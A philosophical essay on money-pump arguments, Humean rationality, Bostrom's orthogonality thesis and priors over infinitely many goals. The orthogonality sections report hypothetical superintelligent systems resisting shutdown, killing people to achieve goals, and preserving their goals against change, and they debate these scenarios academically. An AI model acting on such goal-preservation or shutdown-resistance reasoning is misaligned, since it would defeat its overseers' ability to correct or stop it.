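Completeness is also quite demanding. *Rational Powers in Action II*, a post about a book on instrumental rationality, describes its author's aims of doing their job properly and reading novels. Neither aim settles whether a life with 3,182 novels and barely adequate work is better than one with 3,181 novels and slightly better work. The post defends a "Toleration Constraint", on which a theory of instrumental rationality shouldn't prescribe what agents care about, and decision theory violates it by requiring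 a definite ranking. If this is right, decision theory is less neutral than it looks, though it still doesn't determine whether novels are worth reading.

### Money pumps

The theorem doesn't show that anyone *ought* to satisfy the axioms. The usual argument for satisfying them is that people who don't can lose money and get nothing in return.

In another of Gustafsson's examples, a person can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she has a sweet tooth, so she prefers three to one. Call the cups with one, two and three lumps A, B and C. She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose she will pay $1 to swap any cup for one that she prefers, and that she starts with A:

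1. She pays $1 to swap A for C.
2. She pays $1 to swap C for B.
3. She pays $1 to swap B for A.

She now has the cup she started with and is $3 poorer. No utility function could represent her preferences, because u(A) would have to be greater than u(B), u(B) greater than u(C), and u(C) greater than u(A).

A Humean can accept this criticism because it relies only on the agent's own preferences. She would rather have cup A and her $3 than cup A alone. Gustafsson notes that if she didn't care about money, losing it would not be irrational, and the payment would have to be in something she did care about.

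In *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, Mongin (2012) notes that philosophers have disputed both that such a person can be exploited and that this makes her irrational. He adds that the classic version of the argument doesn't cover every failure of transitivity. Suppose the coffee drinker cares only about taste. She is then indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one. This breaks transitivity, but her preferences don't form a cycle that anyone could charge her for.

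Gustafsson extends the argument by offering her gambles. Suppose a die decides how many lumps she gets:

| Gamble | Die shows 1 or 2 | Die shows 3 or 4 | Die shows 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | three | one | two |
| G2 | one | two | three |
| G3 | two | three | one |

If the die shows 1 or 2, G1 gives her a cup she prefers to the one G2 gives her, and otherwise she is indifferent between the two cups. So she should prefer G1 to G2, and by the same reasoning G2 to G3 and G3 to G1. Someone could exploit this cycle, even though all three gambles give her the same chance of each cup.

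### Can the agent avoid the loss?

One objection is that the coffee drinker could look ahead if she knows about all three offers. Working backwards from the last, she sees that if she holds B, she will pay to swap it for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her holding A and $3 poorer, while refusing it would leave her holding C and only $1 poorer. She prefers to end up with C at that price, so she stops after the first swap. She has paid $1 for a cup she prefers to the one she had, and nobody has exploited her.

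Gustafsson replies with a different series of offers, which he developed with Wlodek Rabinowicz. The coffee drinker again starts with A. The exploiter first offers to go away for $1. If she refuses, he will offer to swap A for B at no charge, and if she refuses that too, he will offer to swap A for C. Again she works backwards. She would accept the last offer, because she prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave her with C, and she prefers B to C, so she would accept that offer too. This means that refusing the first offer would leave her with B. She would rather pay $1 and keep A, so looking ahead leads her to pay, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

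Another objection is that she could be *resolute*, by planning to refuse every offer and sticking to the plan. Gustafsson replies that if she still prefers C to A when the last offer comes, sticking to the plan is irrational because it means acting against her own preference. If the plan changes her preferences so that she no longer prefers C to A, she avoids the loss by giving up the cycle. He counts this as a success for the argument, since its target was the cycle.

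She might instead come to care about keeping to her plan, or about not paying for what she could have had free. She would then care about more than the cups, so "C, after breaking my plan" would be a different outcome from "C", and she could prefer A to it. Gustafsson answers that it is irrational to care about a past plan for its own sake once the reasons for adopting it have gone. In *Money-Pump Arguments* he acknowledges that this answer substantially limits what people may rationally prefer, and so departs from a purely formal approach to decision theory. A Humean who denies that any basic preference is irrational therefore can't use it.

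Gustafsson assumes that whether a person is rational shouldn't depend on the situation she happens to be in. So if the coffee drinker's preferences would force her into an irrational choice in some possible situation, they are irrational even if she never faces that situation, and it doesn't matter that exploiters are rare.

Some critics think that money-pump arguments would also condemn preferences that are clearly rational, such as preferring more money to less. In one example, an exploiter offers someone more money at each of infinitely many steps, but if she accepts every offer, he takes it all back and charges her extra. Someone who prefers more money seems to have a reason to accept every offer, and so to lose. Gustafsson replies that if she foresaw that she would accept every later offer, she would have a reason to refuse the first one, so she can't be rationally required to accept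 them all.

The arguments for the other axioms need more assumptions. Someone who violates completeness might be unable to compare an apple with an orange. She might swap her apple for the orange and then the orange for a slightly worse apple, because she has no preference between the two fruits in either swap. But she doesn't have to make the second swap. To guarantee a loss, Gustafsson needs a longer series of offers and a principle that she should avoid even the risk of ending up with the worse apple. For continuity, he finds only what he calls "almost" a money-pump argument, in which the exploiter gets a fixed payment in return for an arbitrarily small chance of having to hand something over.

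These results establish different things, though people sometimes treat them as a single proof that agents who don't maximise expected utility will lose money. According to *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dutch book arguments, which use bets that guarantee a loss, restrict only an agent's degrees of belief, not her preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies only to agents who satisfy its axioms, so showing that violating them leads to a loss takes a separate argument. Gustafsson gives one for each axiom, and his argument against cycles of strict preference is the most persuasive.

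### A coherent indifference to Tuesdays

Parfit describes a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Whether he is easy to exploit depends on whether his preferences change when Tuesday comes.

Consider first a man whose preferences never change. Write pain(d) for the amount of pain he feels on day d of his life. His utility function is:

u = − Σ pain(d), adding up every day except Tuesdays

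If agony counts as 100 and mild pain as 5, agony on a Tuesday has a utility of 0 and mild pain on a Wednesday has a utility of −5, so he prefers the agony. Suppose he ranks all prospects by their expected utility. His preferences then meet each of the four axioms:

- *Completeness*: every prospect has a number, and of any two numbers either one is larger or they are equal.
- *Transitivity*: if one number is at least as large as a second, and the second at least as large as a third, the first is at least as large as the third.
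- *Independence*: a gamble that gives X with probability p and otherwise Z has an expected utility of p × EU(X) + (1 − p) × EU(Z). If EU(X) is greater than EU(Y), replacing Y with X always raises the total, provided that p is above 0.
- *Continuity*: suppose X, Y and Z have expected utilities x, y and z, with x above y and y above z. He prefers the gamble between X and Z to Y whenever the probability of X is greater than (y − z) / (x − z), and he prefers Y whenever it is smaller.

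For example, let X be a week without pain, Y mild pain on Wednesday and Z agony on Wednesday. The formula gives (−5 + 100) / (0 + 100) = 0.95. So he would risk agony on Wednesday to avoid the mild pain if his chance of escaping pain altogether was better than 95%.

None of these steps depends on what the numbers measure, so they work equally well for a man who ignores pain in months with an "r" in them. He is also safe from the simple money pump. If his utility function also counts money, he makes a swap only when the result, after the payment, has higher utility than what he had. A series of such swaps can't leave him with his original goods and less money, because that would have lower utility.

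This man is closer to Chappell's Indy than to Parfit's man, because even on a Tuesday he wouldn't pay to stop that day's pain. Whether he is really in agony then is a psychological question that the axioms don't cover.

### Preferences that change at midnight

The man in Parfit's own example doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, but he minds it once Tuesday arrives. Suppose he is due to have an operation on Wednesday that will cause 5 units of mild pain. The clinic could operate on Tuesday afternoon instead, but that would cause 100 units. Suppose also that losing a unit of money is as bad for him as a unit of pain. On Monday he values the Wednesday operation at −5 and the Tuesday one at 0, so he pays 1 unit to move it to Tuesday. At midnight he starts to care about Tuesday's pain. He now values the Tuesday operation at −100 and the Wednesday one at −5, so he pays another unit to move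 it back. He ends up with his original appointment and 2 units less money, which is worse than never switching by both his Monday and his Tuesday preferences.

He loses money because his preferences change, not because his attitude to Tuesdays is strange. The man whose indifference never changes has an equally strange attitude and loses nothing. Someone with ordinary tastes can lose in the same way if those tastes change. Suppose a woman with a football ticket would rather see an opera on Monday, so she pays to swap her ticket for an opera ticket. By Tuesday she would rather see the football match, so she pays to swap back. She now has the ticket she started with and less money.

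The change may not even be irrational. If the man doesn't expect it, the clinic can profit only by knowing something he doesn't, and Gustafsson says losing to someone who knows more isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality. If he does expect it, he won't pay on Monday for a move he knows he will reverse.

Foresight doesn't protect him completely, though. Suppose his appointment was originally for Tuesday, and that on Tuesday morning he will be able to pay 1 unit to move it to Wednesday. On Monday the clinic offers to make the appointment final for a fee of 1 unit. He accepts because he foresees that he will otherwise move it the next day. He has paid to keep an appointment he could have kept for free by refusing to pay on both days.

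Brian Hedden has defended people who lose out through a series of choices by comparing them to players in a *prisoner's dilemma*, where two people each do what is best by their own preferences and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Neither need be irrational. Gustafsson replies that the players have different preferences, whereas the person in his money pumps has the same preferences throughout, so her earlier and later selves should be able to coordinate. This is a good answer for the coffee drinker, but it doesn't apply to the man whose preferences change at midnight, because his Monday self and his Tuesday self want different things, much as two players do. Gustafsson also sees nothing irrational in revising one's preferences.

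Sobel's transfer principle would give the man a reason on Monday not to move the operation to Tuesday. But Wallace and Kiesewetter think counting all of a person's future desires may be an unstable compromise, because it is then hard to see why other people's desires shouldn't count too.

Changing terminal goals can therefore lead to losses, and an agent who foresees a change often has an instrumental reason to prevent it, because its later self may stop pursuing what it wants now. But this reason applies to good and bad goals alike. At most, the sure loss is an objection to the agent's instability, and it isn't evidence about whether either goal was worth having.

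### Broome's dilemma for Humeans

So far, decision theory seems to suit a Humean who thinks that reason requires only consistency. Broome (1993) calls this position *moderate* Humeanism, to distinguish it from the *extreme* view that reason allows any pattern of preferences. In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, he argues that the moderate position is unstable.

His example is Maurice. Given a choice between Rome and mountaineering, Maurice prefers Rome. Given a choice between home and Rome, he prefers home. But given a choice between mountaineering and home, he prefers mountaineering. This looks like the coffee drinker's cycle, but Maurice has an explanation. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, and staying at home when he could have gone to Rome wouldn't. So he thinks there are really four outcomes, which he ranks as follows:

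1. home after refusing Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home after refusing mountaineering

There is no cycle in this list, so Maurice has not broken transitivity.

But anyone can do this. The coffee drinker can say that one lump when the alternative was two is a different outcome from one lump when the alternative was three. If every outcome includes the rejected option, each outcome can appear in only one choice between two options. Transitivity applies only when an outcome appears in two preferences, as B does when someone prefers A to B and B to C. So if people can split outcomes freely, no set of choices between pairs of options can violate transitivity.

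Maurice does need some further preferences to be transitive. He must rank staying at home after refusing Rome above going mountaineering. But nobody could offer him that choice, because if mountaineering were available, staying at home would mean refusing it. Philosophers call preferences of this kind *non-practical*. Transitivity still restricts them, but it no longer restricts the ones he could act on.

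*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) describes two rules that Broome suggests to avoid the conclusion that rationality allows any preferences at all. The first treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. The second lets people split outcomes as they like, but says that reason sometimes requires them to be indifferent between the results. Both rules make some preferences irrational in themselves, even if they are consistent with everything else the person wants. A Humean can't accept this and remain a Humean. But if she rejects both rules, Broome says, she has to take the extreme position that rationality allows "any pattern of practical preferences whatsoever".

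She can't solve this by banning splits. Mamou recounts an example from Amartya Sen, in which a guest chooses between two pieces of fruit and his host gets the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when the choice is between a small apple and a big one, he politely takes the small one. If splits are banned, the outcomes are only pieces of fruit and his choices form a cycle, but it would be absurd to call him irrational for being polite.

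Gustafsson accepts a rule much like Broome's, on which two outcomes count as the same exactly when reason requires indifference between them. He thinks Maurice may rationally care about being a coward but not, in itself, about which option he turned down. This lets Gustafsson keep his money-pump arguments, because an exploiter can offer Maurice a real choice between going mountaineering and staying at home without being a coward. It also confirms part of Broome's argument, because the best-developed defence of the axioms relies on judgments about what it is rational to care about.

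### Can a Humean answer Broome?

In reply to Broome, James Dreier thinks that Maurice may treat staying home after refusing Rome and staying home after refusing mountaineering as different outcomes if he really cares about the difference. Maurice is rational if he has the non-practical preference that his explanation implies, which is to rank staying home after refusing Rome above going mountaineering, because only refusing mountaineering seems cowardly to him. If he hadn't noticed the cycle, or noticed it and didn't care, his preferences are irrational.

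On this view, transitivity still rules out some preferences. The coffee drinker cares about sugar and taste, not about which cup she turned down, so if she split the outcomes on that basis to avoid the charge of irrationality, she would be misdescribing what she wants. Dreier's test depends only on whether Maurice is concerned about cowardice, not on whether anyone approves of that concern.

Mamou objects that the test can give the wrong answer. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to staying home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers staying home to Rome, because going to Italy when she could have stayed home makes her homesick. Her choices seem reasonable, but she fails the test that Maurice passes, because she doesn't prefer staying home after refusing Rome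 to going mountaineering.

This seems to show only that one has to apply the test to the right outcome. Mauricette distinguishes between two ways of going to Rome, not two ways of staying at home, and she does care about that difference. Mamou accepts that Dreier could broaden the test to cover all such preferences, but thinks it would then demand too many comparisons. That would be a problem if people had to make every comparison in advance, but Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two things if one were to compare them, much as a calculator can add numbers it has never added before. A Humean could treat Maurice's and Mauricette's preferences in the same way.

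Mamou's own defence is that Broome asks decision theory to do something outside its scope. Every description of a choice comes with the assumption that it includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice can offer the list with three outcomes or the list with four, but he can't claim both are complete. He is irrational if the shorter list is complete, but not if the longer one is. The axioms apply only after someone has settled which list is complete, and moderate Humeanism, as Mamou understands it, is a view about what happens after that. He thinks the question of how to describe choices belongs to a separate theory, and he admits that an argument against Humeans might still succeed there.

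This mostly postpones Broome's question, since we still need to know what makes a description right. A Humean would naturally answer that it must match what the agent cares about, which is close to Dreier's view. Philip Pettit makes a similar suggestion, which Mamou also discusses. Pettit thinks people want things for their properties, so decision theory needs an account of which properties matter to the agent to distinguish outcomes.

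If Maurice's rationality depends on preferences he could never act on, as these replies hold, his choices alone can't show whether he is rational. Wallace and Kiesewetter point out a similar problem for theorists who define preferences by what people choose, since almost anything a person does could count as maximising her utility. So a moderate Humean has to treat preferences as real states of mind that go beyond behaviour. Most Humeans can probably accept this, since Hume thought of passions as states that people feel.

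Dreier's reply therefore seems to save moderate Humeanism, though in a more permissive form than its defenders may have expected. Someone who cared about the right differences could rationally make any set of choices, however odd. An agent is still irrational if their preferences form a cycle and they don't care about anything that would break it.

Even if Broome is right, his argument shows only that reason must rule out some preferences, not which ones. To use it against the man with a stable indifference to Tuesdays, a critic would have to add that reason requires people to be indifferent about the day of the week on which they suffer. Agony on Tuesday and agony on Wednesday would then count as the same outcome. Since the man's function gives the first a utility of 0 and the second −100, it would assign two numbers to a single outcome and so would no longer be a utility function. But this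 criticism depends on the added premise, which Parfit and Hubin disagree about.

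## Can a highly intelligent mind have any goal at all?

Parfit may be right that it is irrational not to care about pain on future Tuesdays, but a highly intelligent mind could still be indifferent to it. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a mind with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. The thesis is not about which goals are reasonable. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as orthogonal (perpendicular) axes of a graph on which almost every point represents a possible agent.

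"In principle" means that an agent such as Bostrom's sand-counter is logically possible, even if nobody ever builds one. "More or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple mind might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, or the processing power to connect that goal to its decisions. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom calls these constraints weak, but Lincoln Cannon thinks at least two are strong (*How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?*, 2012). The limits on memory and processing power mainly affect simple minds, though, so they do little to restrict what a highly intelligent mind could want.

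### Intelligence without full rationality

The man who ignores future Tuesdays could be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense, which is roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means. He could forecast how much each operation would hurt, find the cheapest clinic and book a Tuesday. If Parfit is right, he is substantively irrational, but he can still be an excellent planner. The thesis therefore doesn't depend on the Humean view that no terminal goal is irrational in itself.

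Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, objects that someone like this is not a good planner, because his goals change twice a week and a good planner would keep them stable. This is a fair criticism of the man whose preferences change at midnight, but it doesn't apply to the man whose indifference to Tuesdays never changes.

The thesis doesn't depend on the *Humean theory of motivation* either, which says that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If this theory is true, it supports Bostrom's thesis, because a mind could learn facts about right and wrong without being moved by them. If it is false, believing that cruelty is wrong could by itself make someone want to avoid cruelty. But Bostrom points out that a very intelligent mind might have stronger desires, or might never form the belief. He also suggests that people might build a mind so alien that nothing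 in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires, although it is hard to say what it would mean for such a mind to have a goal.

Replacing "intelligent" with "fully rational" makes the thesis much more controversial. A fully rational agent responds correctly to its reasons, so it can't have a goal that reason rules out. If Parfit is right, such an agent can't ignore future Tuesdays, and if the Kantians are right, it can't be indifferent to other people. Only the Humean view places no limit on a fully rational agent's terminal goals, except that they must fit together. Bostrom's thesis is about intelligence, so Parfit could accept it without changing his mind about reasons. A proof that a superintelligent sand-counter is possible wouldn't show that counting sand is a rational goal.

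### Armstrong's argument

In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be less efficient, or to impress people who want it to be less efficient. He also excludes goals too complicated for the agent to use. If it took five planets' worth of material to describe a goal, or twenty years to check what the goal was, no agent could pursue it intelligently. He does allow impossible goals, since an intelligent agent could spend its time trying to disprove a basic rule of logic.

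Armstrong starts with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI does whatever will earn it the most reward, and its method is the same whatever the reward is for. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong adds a thought experiment in which an agent with similarly unlimited resources has some goal G and tries to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue G as effectively as possible. If the designer would succeed, an intelligent machine with goal G can exist, even though the designer itself is impossible in practice.

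This isn't quite a proof, because someone who denies the thesis can say that the designer would fail. But Armstrong argues that they would then have to hold that a human society with huge resources, a strong motive and a million years to work on the problem would also fail to design an efficient machine with goal G. Since he counts a society as a kind of agent, they would also have to hold that no well-resourced society could achieve G itself, however much it wanted to. He thinks this goes against everything we know about human nature.

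Armstrong also argues that if people can build human-level minds, they could build them with a very wide range of goals. Human beings already include saints, serial killers and conceptual artists, and the things they do as a means to something else vary even more. Most people would do almost anything if threatened with a gun, and they would be no less intelligent for it. Armstrong suggests building a single machine with two parts, which play the roles of the threatened person and the gunman. The first part would be intelligent and want above all to survive. The second could be simple, because it would only have to check for progress towards G and punish the first part if there was none.

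One could object that the intelligent part still wants only to survive and pursues G as a means to that. Armstrong avoids this objection by using a loose definition, under which an agent has a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting points. The machine as a whole meets that definition. It is less clear whether the machine wants G for its own sake, in the sense that interests philosophers.

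For minds far more intelligent than ours, Armstrong considers two ways the thesis could fail. *Convergence* would mean that every superintelligence people designed ended up with one of a small set of goals. *Incompleteness* would mean only that there were some large categories of goals such a superintelligence could not have. He finds convergence very unlikely, because designers who expected it would do everything they could to prevent it. He admits that his arguments are weaker against incompleteness.

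His best argument concerns an *Oracle*, a superintelligent machine that answers questions about the consequences of actions. Suppose someone connects an Oracle to an ordinary machine whose goal is to count sand. The ordinary machine asks what each available action would lead to, then takes the one that would give the most accurate count. Together the two machines would be a superintelligent sand-counter. Anyone who thinks a superintelligent sand-counter is impossible must therefore think either that Oracles are impossible too or that their predictions could never be used this way. The argument is persuasive if an Oracle will answer anyone's questions. But someone who thinks that intelligence brings moral concern could reply that an intelligent enough Oracle would refuse to help with a bad plan.

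### Would an intelligent mind question its goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding means to given ends. They object to an argument that uses the thesis to conclude that AI could wipe out humanity. The argument's other premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They think this premise is about *general* intelligence, which covers every important human ability, including the ability to think about one's goals. Even someone brought up to care only about making paperclips could come to wonder whether there was any point in it.

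Müller and Cannon give the example of a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about such a machine imagine that it would realise it can't win if someone switches it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. To work this out, it would have to consider its situation beyond the game. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could do this couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

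Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligent machine could certainly consider the idea that something is more important than winning at Go, but might not accept it. Intelligence also involves rejecting falsehoods, so a more intelligent mind is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "important" means "important for winning at Go", then nothing is more important than winning. The machine might agree that killing people breaks the Ten Commandments or causes suffering without caring about either.

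Häggström also explains why reflection would seldom change a machine's final goal. Suppose a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible considers whether to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would lead to, and it will nearly always find that keeping its present goal leads to more. He allows for exceptions. For example, a more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine changes its goal, and promise to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The first machine would then adopt the new goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

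Häggström admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a highly intelligent mind can have a fixed final goal of this kind. A simpler reply is that the thesis is only about what can exist. People sometimes reconsider their goals, which shows that intelligent minds can do so, but to refute the thesis Müller and Cannon would have to show that every sufficiently intelligent mind must give up its strange goals. They describe the thesis as denying any connection between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals, but Bostrom's version allows one.

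They do have a good point about AIXI, which cannot revise its reward function. It therefore shows only that a mind could pursue a goal extremely well without questioning it, not that a mind capable of questioning its goals could keep any goal at all.

More recent papers still disagree about how independent intelligence and values are. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) answers the objection that a truly intelligent agent would look far ahead, consider everyone affected and avoid irreversible losses, because these things affect its chances of achieving any goal. It replies that intelligence is the ability to pursue a given goal, and that asking whether the goal is worth pursuing takes wisdom. This is partly a matter of definition, since Müller and Cannon would count such questioning as part of general intelligence. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* claims that any agent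 that pursues goals will come to judge their relative value. A planner must rank its instrumental goals, but it can do so by how well they serve its terminal goal, without judging the terminal goal itself.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that evolved intelligence is never free of values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. It therefore considers the paperclip machine highly unrealistic. Bostrom could accept much of this, since he expects intelligent aliens to care about things like food, injury and their young. But his thesis also covers minds that didn't evolve, and the way evolution links intelligence to values doesn't rule out other links.

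### Do complicated goals lead to ethics?

Petersen thinks that a superintelligent machine with a complicated goal would probably become ethical. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" is vague, because it leaves open whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn exactly what its goal is.

It is hard to see how a machine could learn a *final* goal. If it corrects the goal by some further standard, that standard seems to have been its real final goal all along. If it has no further standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen's answer is that a mind can make a vague goal more precise by looking for coherence, which means adjusting its goals and beliefs until they fit together. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide this process but too formal to be a goal itself. From there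 he argues roughly as follows:

1. A coherent agent's plans must fit with the goals of its future selves.
2. Software can copy and divide itself, so there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and its descendants.
3. There is no sharp line between its past self and the people who designed it either, so it should consult their goals to work out its own.
4. The designers' goals are connected to other people's in the same way, so the machine ends up looking for a goal that fits with everyone's.

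Petersen thinks that looking for such a goal plausibly is ethical reasoning. The machine would realise that its designers wanted useful paperclips, and paperclips are useful only if there are people with paper to clip.

The third step is the weakest. An agent has an instrumental reason to make sure its future selves share its goals, but this gives it no reason to serve the goals of whoever came before it. A woman can understand why her parents wanted her to be a lawyer and still not want to be one. Petersen acknowledges the objection that Caligula could be coherent and cruel, and relies on the blurred lines between individuals to argue from coherence to ethics. But someone who stopped seeing a sharp line between herself and others might care less about herself instead of more about them.

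He also concedes that his argument may not work for simple goals. Programmers might specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, and the machine would have nothing left to learn about what a paperclip is. He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligent machines will automatically be ethical. *Value convergence through rational inquiry* makes a more limited suggestion. It accepts the thesis in general but argues that the thesis doesn't directly address goals that point to something the agent has to discover. For example, two minds that both wanted to do whatever is truly valuable might come to agree, but a mind that wanted paperclips needn't agree with them.

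### Would knowing what is good change what a mind wants?

Moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts, have a more direct objection:

1. There are objective facts about what is right or worth pursuing.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent mind would come to know them.
3. Any such mind that knew them would act on them.
4. So no sufficiently intelligent mind would pursue a seriously wrong goal.

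Häggström calls it a "tall order" for all three premises to be true, because philosophers dispute each one. But he accepts that if they are, his defence of the paperclip machine mostly fails. If minds revise their goals over time, they might all end up with the one goal that morality prescribes, or they might end up with almost any goal. Crediting Armstrong, Häggström adds that there are possibilities in between, where minds end up with one of a limited number of goals.

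Bostrom rejects the second premise. He thinks a mind could be superb at planning but lack some other faculty needed to understand moral facts fully. *The domain of orthogonality* disagrees, and argues that if moral truths motivate by themselves, they rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph.

The answer depends on whether a mind that is good at prediction and planning would also have moral knowledge. To predict how people will behave, a mind must know what they *believe* is right and wrong, and perhaps why. It doesn't obviously need to know whether they are correct. A moral realist who thinks anyone who reasons well enough can discover moral facts, just as they can mathematical facts, will find it hard to believe that a superintelligent mind could miss them.

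The third premise is doubtful too. Many philosophers accept moral internalism, the view that anyone who judges an action to be right must have *some* motivation to do it. This doesn't imply that the motivation will outweigh their other motivations. Howard agrees that a long life is better than avoiding his injections, but still refuses them. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, also argues that people who use internalism against the thesis misunderstand what internalism implies.

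### Possible combinations and common ones

Both sides have used scientists as evidence. Armstrong notes that great scientists have ranged from humanitarians such as Darwin to people who did evil things, such as Philipp Lenard, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who supported the Nazis. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* quotes Aaronson as rejecting what he calls the practical version of the thesis because anyone who accepts it can't see education as a means of moral improvement.

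Armstrong and Aaronson can both be right. Lenard shows that a brilliant physicist can have terrible aims, even if such people are rare. If education usually makes people better, intelligence and good aims may often go together, and Bostrom's thesis doesn't deny that.

The word "orthogonal" makes this easy to miss. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points to discussions on a statistics forum in which the most popular comments take it to mean "not correlated". If G is having a certain goal and I is being highly intelligent, the claim that they are statistically independent is:

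P(G | I) = P(G)

The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that a mind can combine a given goal with a given level of intelligence. If goals and intelligence were also statistically independent, learning that a mind is highly intelligent would not change the probability that it has a particular goal.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives Bostrom's thesis a modest reading, on which training a very capable AI system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. On this reading, the thesis could be true if 99 in every 100 highly intelligent minds cared about human welfare and the other one cared about counting sand, or if the proportions were reversed.

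## Can all possible goals be treated as equally likely?

Possible goals can all have the same probability only if the list of them is finite. Equal probabilities seem a fair starting point if a mind could have almost any goal. With six possible goals, each would get 1/6, but the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities.

### An endless list of goals

Suppose we consider only goals that someone could describe in a finite number of letters and symbols. There are infinitely many of these, since an agent could want to own one paperclip, two, or any other number. We can still put them in a numbered list by starting with the shortest descriptions and sorting those of the same length alphabetically. Mathematicians call a set *countable* if its members can be put in a numbered list.

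Suppose also that the agent has exactly one of these goals. The probability that its goal is somewhere on the list is then 1. By the standard rules, this must equal the sum of the probabilities of the individual goals, even though the list never ends. The rule that probabilities add up over endless lists is called *countable additivity*. If every goal has the same probability p, there are two cases:

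- If p is greater than 0, the sum eventually passes 1. For example, if p is one in a million, the first million goals use up all the probability and the next one takes the total over 1.
- If p is 0, the sum is 0 + 0 + 0 + …, which is 0, although the agent certainly has one of the goals.

The sum isn't 1 in either case, so no prior that obeys countable additivity can treat all the goals on an endless list equally.

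This is surprising because a fair draw from an endless list seems easy to imagine. The University of Pittsburgh's *Paradox* says people would expect a whole number drawn at random to have a 1/2 chance of being odd and a 1/3 chance of being divisible by 3. But these expectations conflict with countable additivity.

### De Finetti's way out

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti thought that a fair draw made sense, so he gave up countable additivity. He required only *finite additivity*, meaning that probabilities add up over finite lists. Each goal and any finite set of goals can then have a probability of 0, while the whole list has a probability of 1. *How to choose a natural number at random?* quotes his view that people must either exclude problems about a randomly chosen integer or "forego conclusions based on complete additivity".

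Finite additivity seems to expose people to a sure loss. Suppose Nora thinks each goal on the list has a probability of 0. A ticket that pays £1 if the agent has goal 1 is worth nothing to her, so she has no reason to keep it. The same is true of the tickets for every other goal. But if she gives them all away, exactly one will win, and she is certain to lose £1.

Some philosophers think de Finetti can answer this argument. Bartha (2004), in *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*, proposes a slightly more general way of using bets to test probabilities, which lets people drop countable additivity for this lottery. Howson (2014), in *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation*, thinks the argument from sure losses is mistaken, though he accepts that de Finetti's approach has some counterintuitive results.

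*Beyond finite additivity* (Howson, 2024) discusses one such result, which comes from the mathematician Lester Dubins. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide how to choose an agent's goal. If it lands heads, she uses de Finetti's fair draw. If it lands tails, she uses a draw in which goal 1 has a probability of 1/2, goal 2 has 1/4, goal 3 has 1/8 and so on. We then learn that the agent has goal 7. This had a probability of 1/128 under tails and 0 under heads, so by Bayes' rule we should be certain that the coin landed tails.

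We would have reached the same conclusion whichever goal we had learned about. So before learning anything, we think the chance of tails is 1/2, but we know we will soon be certain of tails. Howson argues in an earlier paper that a puzzle of this kind is not a real paradox, and that people who accept only finite additivity should stop treating Bayes' rule as a general rule for updating their beliefs. That is a serious loss for anyone who wants to work out an agent's goal from evidence.

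De Finetti's approach also doesn't determine what share of all goals are of a certain kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Infinity* points out that renumbering the tickets in a 90-ticket lottery makes no difference. But suppose the odd-numbered goals on an endless list are harmless and the even-numbered ones are harmful. As we go down the list, the harmful share approaches a half. If we rearrange the same goals so that two harmless ones come before each harmful one, it approaches a third. Both lists contain every goal, because we never run out of either kind. The claim that "most possible goals are harmful" therefore has no clear meaning until someone specifies how to measure the shares.

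### Priors that favour some goals

Anyone who keeps countable additivity must assign some goals a higher probability than others. At most 100 goals can have a probability of 1% or more, because otherwise the total would exceed 100%. For the same reason, at most a million can have a probability of one in a million or more.

Every such prior also puts nearly all its weight on a finite number of goals. As we add up the probabilities in order, the running total gets as close to 1 as we like. It must therefore pass 0.999 at some point on the list, and the infinitely many goals after that point share less than 0.001 between them. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first n goals have a total probability of:

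1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ = 1 − 1/2ⁿ

For the first ten goals this is 1,023/1,024, or about 99.9%.

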